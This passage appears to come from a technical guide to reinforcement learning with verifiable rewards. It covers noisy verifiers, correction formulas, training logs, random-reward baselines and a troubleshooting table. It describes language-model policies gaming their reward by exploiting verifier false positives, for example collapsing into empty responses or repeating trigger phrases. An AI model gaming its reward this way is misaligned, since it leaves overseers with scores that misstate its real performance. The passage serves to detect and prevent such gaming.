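Random errors are not always harmless. In the table above, rejecting half of the correct answers cost OLMo 13.5 points within the fixed 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi's survey identifies several conditions that raise the cost:

- The model matters. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.
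- Errors within a group do more harm than errors that affect the whole group. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups cost less than 2.
- At the same J, false positives cost more than false negatives. At J = 0.3, a programming model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, against 20.8 with no errors.
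- A fixed training budget, together with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can turn a delay into a permanent loss. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, trained under both and without GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates. Random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

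More compute does not necessarily recover the accuracy lost to errors in the reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random reward errors. Increasing the number of responses per question did not eliminate the loss in accuracy.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows both error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction. For a reward r of 0 or 1, it amounts to

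corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) / J

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones, J = 1 − 0.01 − 0.14 = 0.85. The corrected reward is then 0.99 / 0.85 = 1.165 for an accepted answer and −0.01 / 0.85 = −0.012 for a rejected one. A correct answer earns 0.86 × 1.165 − 0.14 × 0.012 = 1.00 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this shift and rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small, since at J = 0.1 every acceptance would count about ten times as much.

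Their forward correction instead reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. The trainer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based verifier's rejections to a small language model. In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues measured a smaller gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward.

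The forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, even when they supplied the true error rates. These errors depend on the question and coincide with mistakes the policy already tends to make, so an average rate can't describe them. Replacing 10% of the references lowered scores by 1.5 points over five mathematics benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. Only rechecking the reference answers worked. Neither correction has been tested against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, so it is still necessary to find the loophole even when the error rate is known.

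### What to log during training

The log should show the share of responses in each outcome class and the average of each reward component, because the total alone can mislead. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones 0 and unparseable ones −0.5. A policy that starts with 30% correct, 30% wrong and 40% unparseable responses averages 0.10. If it learns only to box its answers, so that 68% are wrong and 2% unparseable, the average rises to 0.29 while the share of correct answers stays at 30%.

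Another useful figure is the share of groups in which only the format or length terms vary. If this share grows, the policy is learning more from those terms.

It is impossible to tell from a log of the verifier's verdicts how many accepted answers are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed verifier. If two sets of true labels agree on the rejected answers but differ on the accepted ones, training proceeds identically under both and leaves the same record. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises from 5% to 20%, the reward improves but the share of correct responses falls from 57% to 56%.

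The trainer therefore needs labels from another source. At regular intervals, a person, a stronger language model, or a stricter verifier that shares no code with the training verifier should judge a sample of accepted responses. If a fault affects 1% of accepted responses, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one example. Judging a separate sample of rejected responses shows whether false negatives are increasing as the policy changes its notation.

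Checks should be frequent because a policy can quickly learn to exploit the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 5 of 10 runs with a language-model judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. Since the other five did not, one successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe. In another experiment, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Listing the most common accepted responses would expose both failures.

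A perfect but expensive verifier can also supply some of the rewards. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, accuracy mostly recovered from the errors that had limited it. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the fault could return once the perfect verifier was removed.

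### Baseline runs and random rewards

After training, the designer should compare the full-reward run with runs from the same checkpoint that each leave out one added term. Each run should change only one thing, unlike the *SimpleRL-Zoo* comparison, which combined a stricter format with a negative reward. A run with the correctness reward alone shows whether the added terms helped overall.

Two further runs ignore correctness altogether. One rewards any response with a box, and the other assigns rewards by coin toss. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that such rewards can improve a model almost as much as real ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and measured the change on MATH-500, on which it had scored 49.4% before training:

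| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong reference | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

Without the random-reward run, a designer could credit any new reward with 21 points that this model would have gained anyway. The true rewards added only 7.7 points more. The random reward gave Llama and OLMo models little or no gain and sometimes lowered their scores. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the true one changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

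Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on updates, which can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code without running it. Its responses with code were 60.9% accurate, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%.

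*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the effect to test questions that leaked into the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that the prompt already elicits useful behaviour and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

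Under any of these explanations, results from one model family can't establish that a reward works. This weakens much of the existing evidence, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A sound comparison needs models from at least two families and some test questions newer than all of those models.

Finally, scoring the saved outputs again with a second extractor shows how much of a gain is only formatting, and it requires no new training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and its version after RLVR on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points with an extractor that also read answers stated outside the box. So 82% of the gain came from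 where the models wrote their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained differently, almost none of the gain was formatting, so the check has to be repeated for each model and extractor.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward never leaves its minimum | Extraction fails, or the questions are too hard | Run the hand-made responses, then look for correct answers with a lenient extractor |
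| "No verdict" count jumps | Timeouts, crashes or a new answer format | Rerun those responses one at a time |
| Reward rises but the share of correct answers doesn't | The policy is learning the format or avoiding a penalty | Plot each component and outcome class separately |
| Reward nears its maximum within a few dozen steps | The verifier accepts almost anything | Submit answers that are known to be wrong |
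| Reward rises while the independent check falls | The policy has found a false positive | Read the most common accepted responses, fix the verifier and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| Training reward rises but held-out accuracy doesn't | Wrong reference answers or incomplete tests | Check by hand the questions with the largest gains |
| Many groups contain only rejected responses | Hard questions or false negatives | Check rejections from those groups by hand |
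| Parse failures fall while short wrong answers increase | Guessing avoids the penalty | Repeat from the same checkpoint without the penalty |
| Abstentions approach 100% | The penalty for wrong answers is too large for the policy's accuracy | Force the policy to answer and measure its accuracy |
| Truncated responses increase | Looping, or filtering that spares unfinished responses | Read a sample and compare with a run that scores them as wrong |
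| Length and accuracy on hard questions fall together | The length penalty is too strong | Remove it and compare accuracy by difficulty |
| A coin-toss reward gains nearly as much as the real one | Existing habits of the model, or leaked test questions | Repeat with another model family and newer questions |
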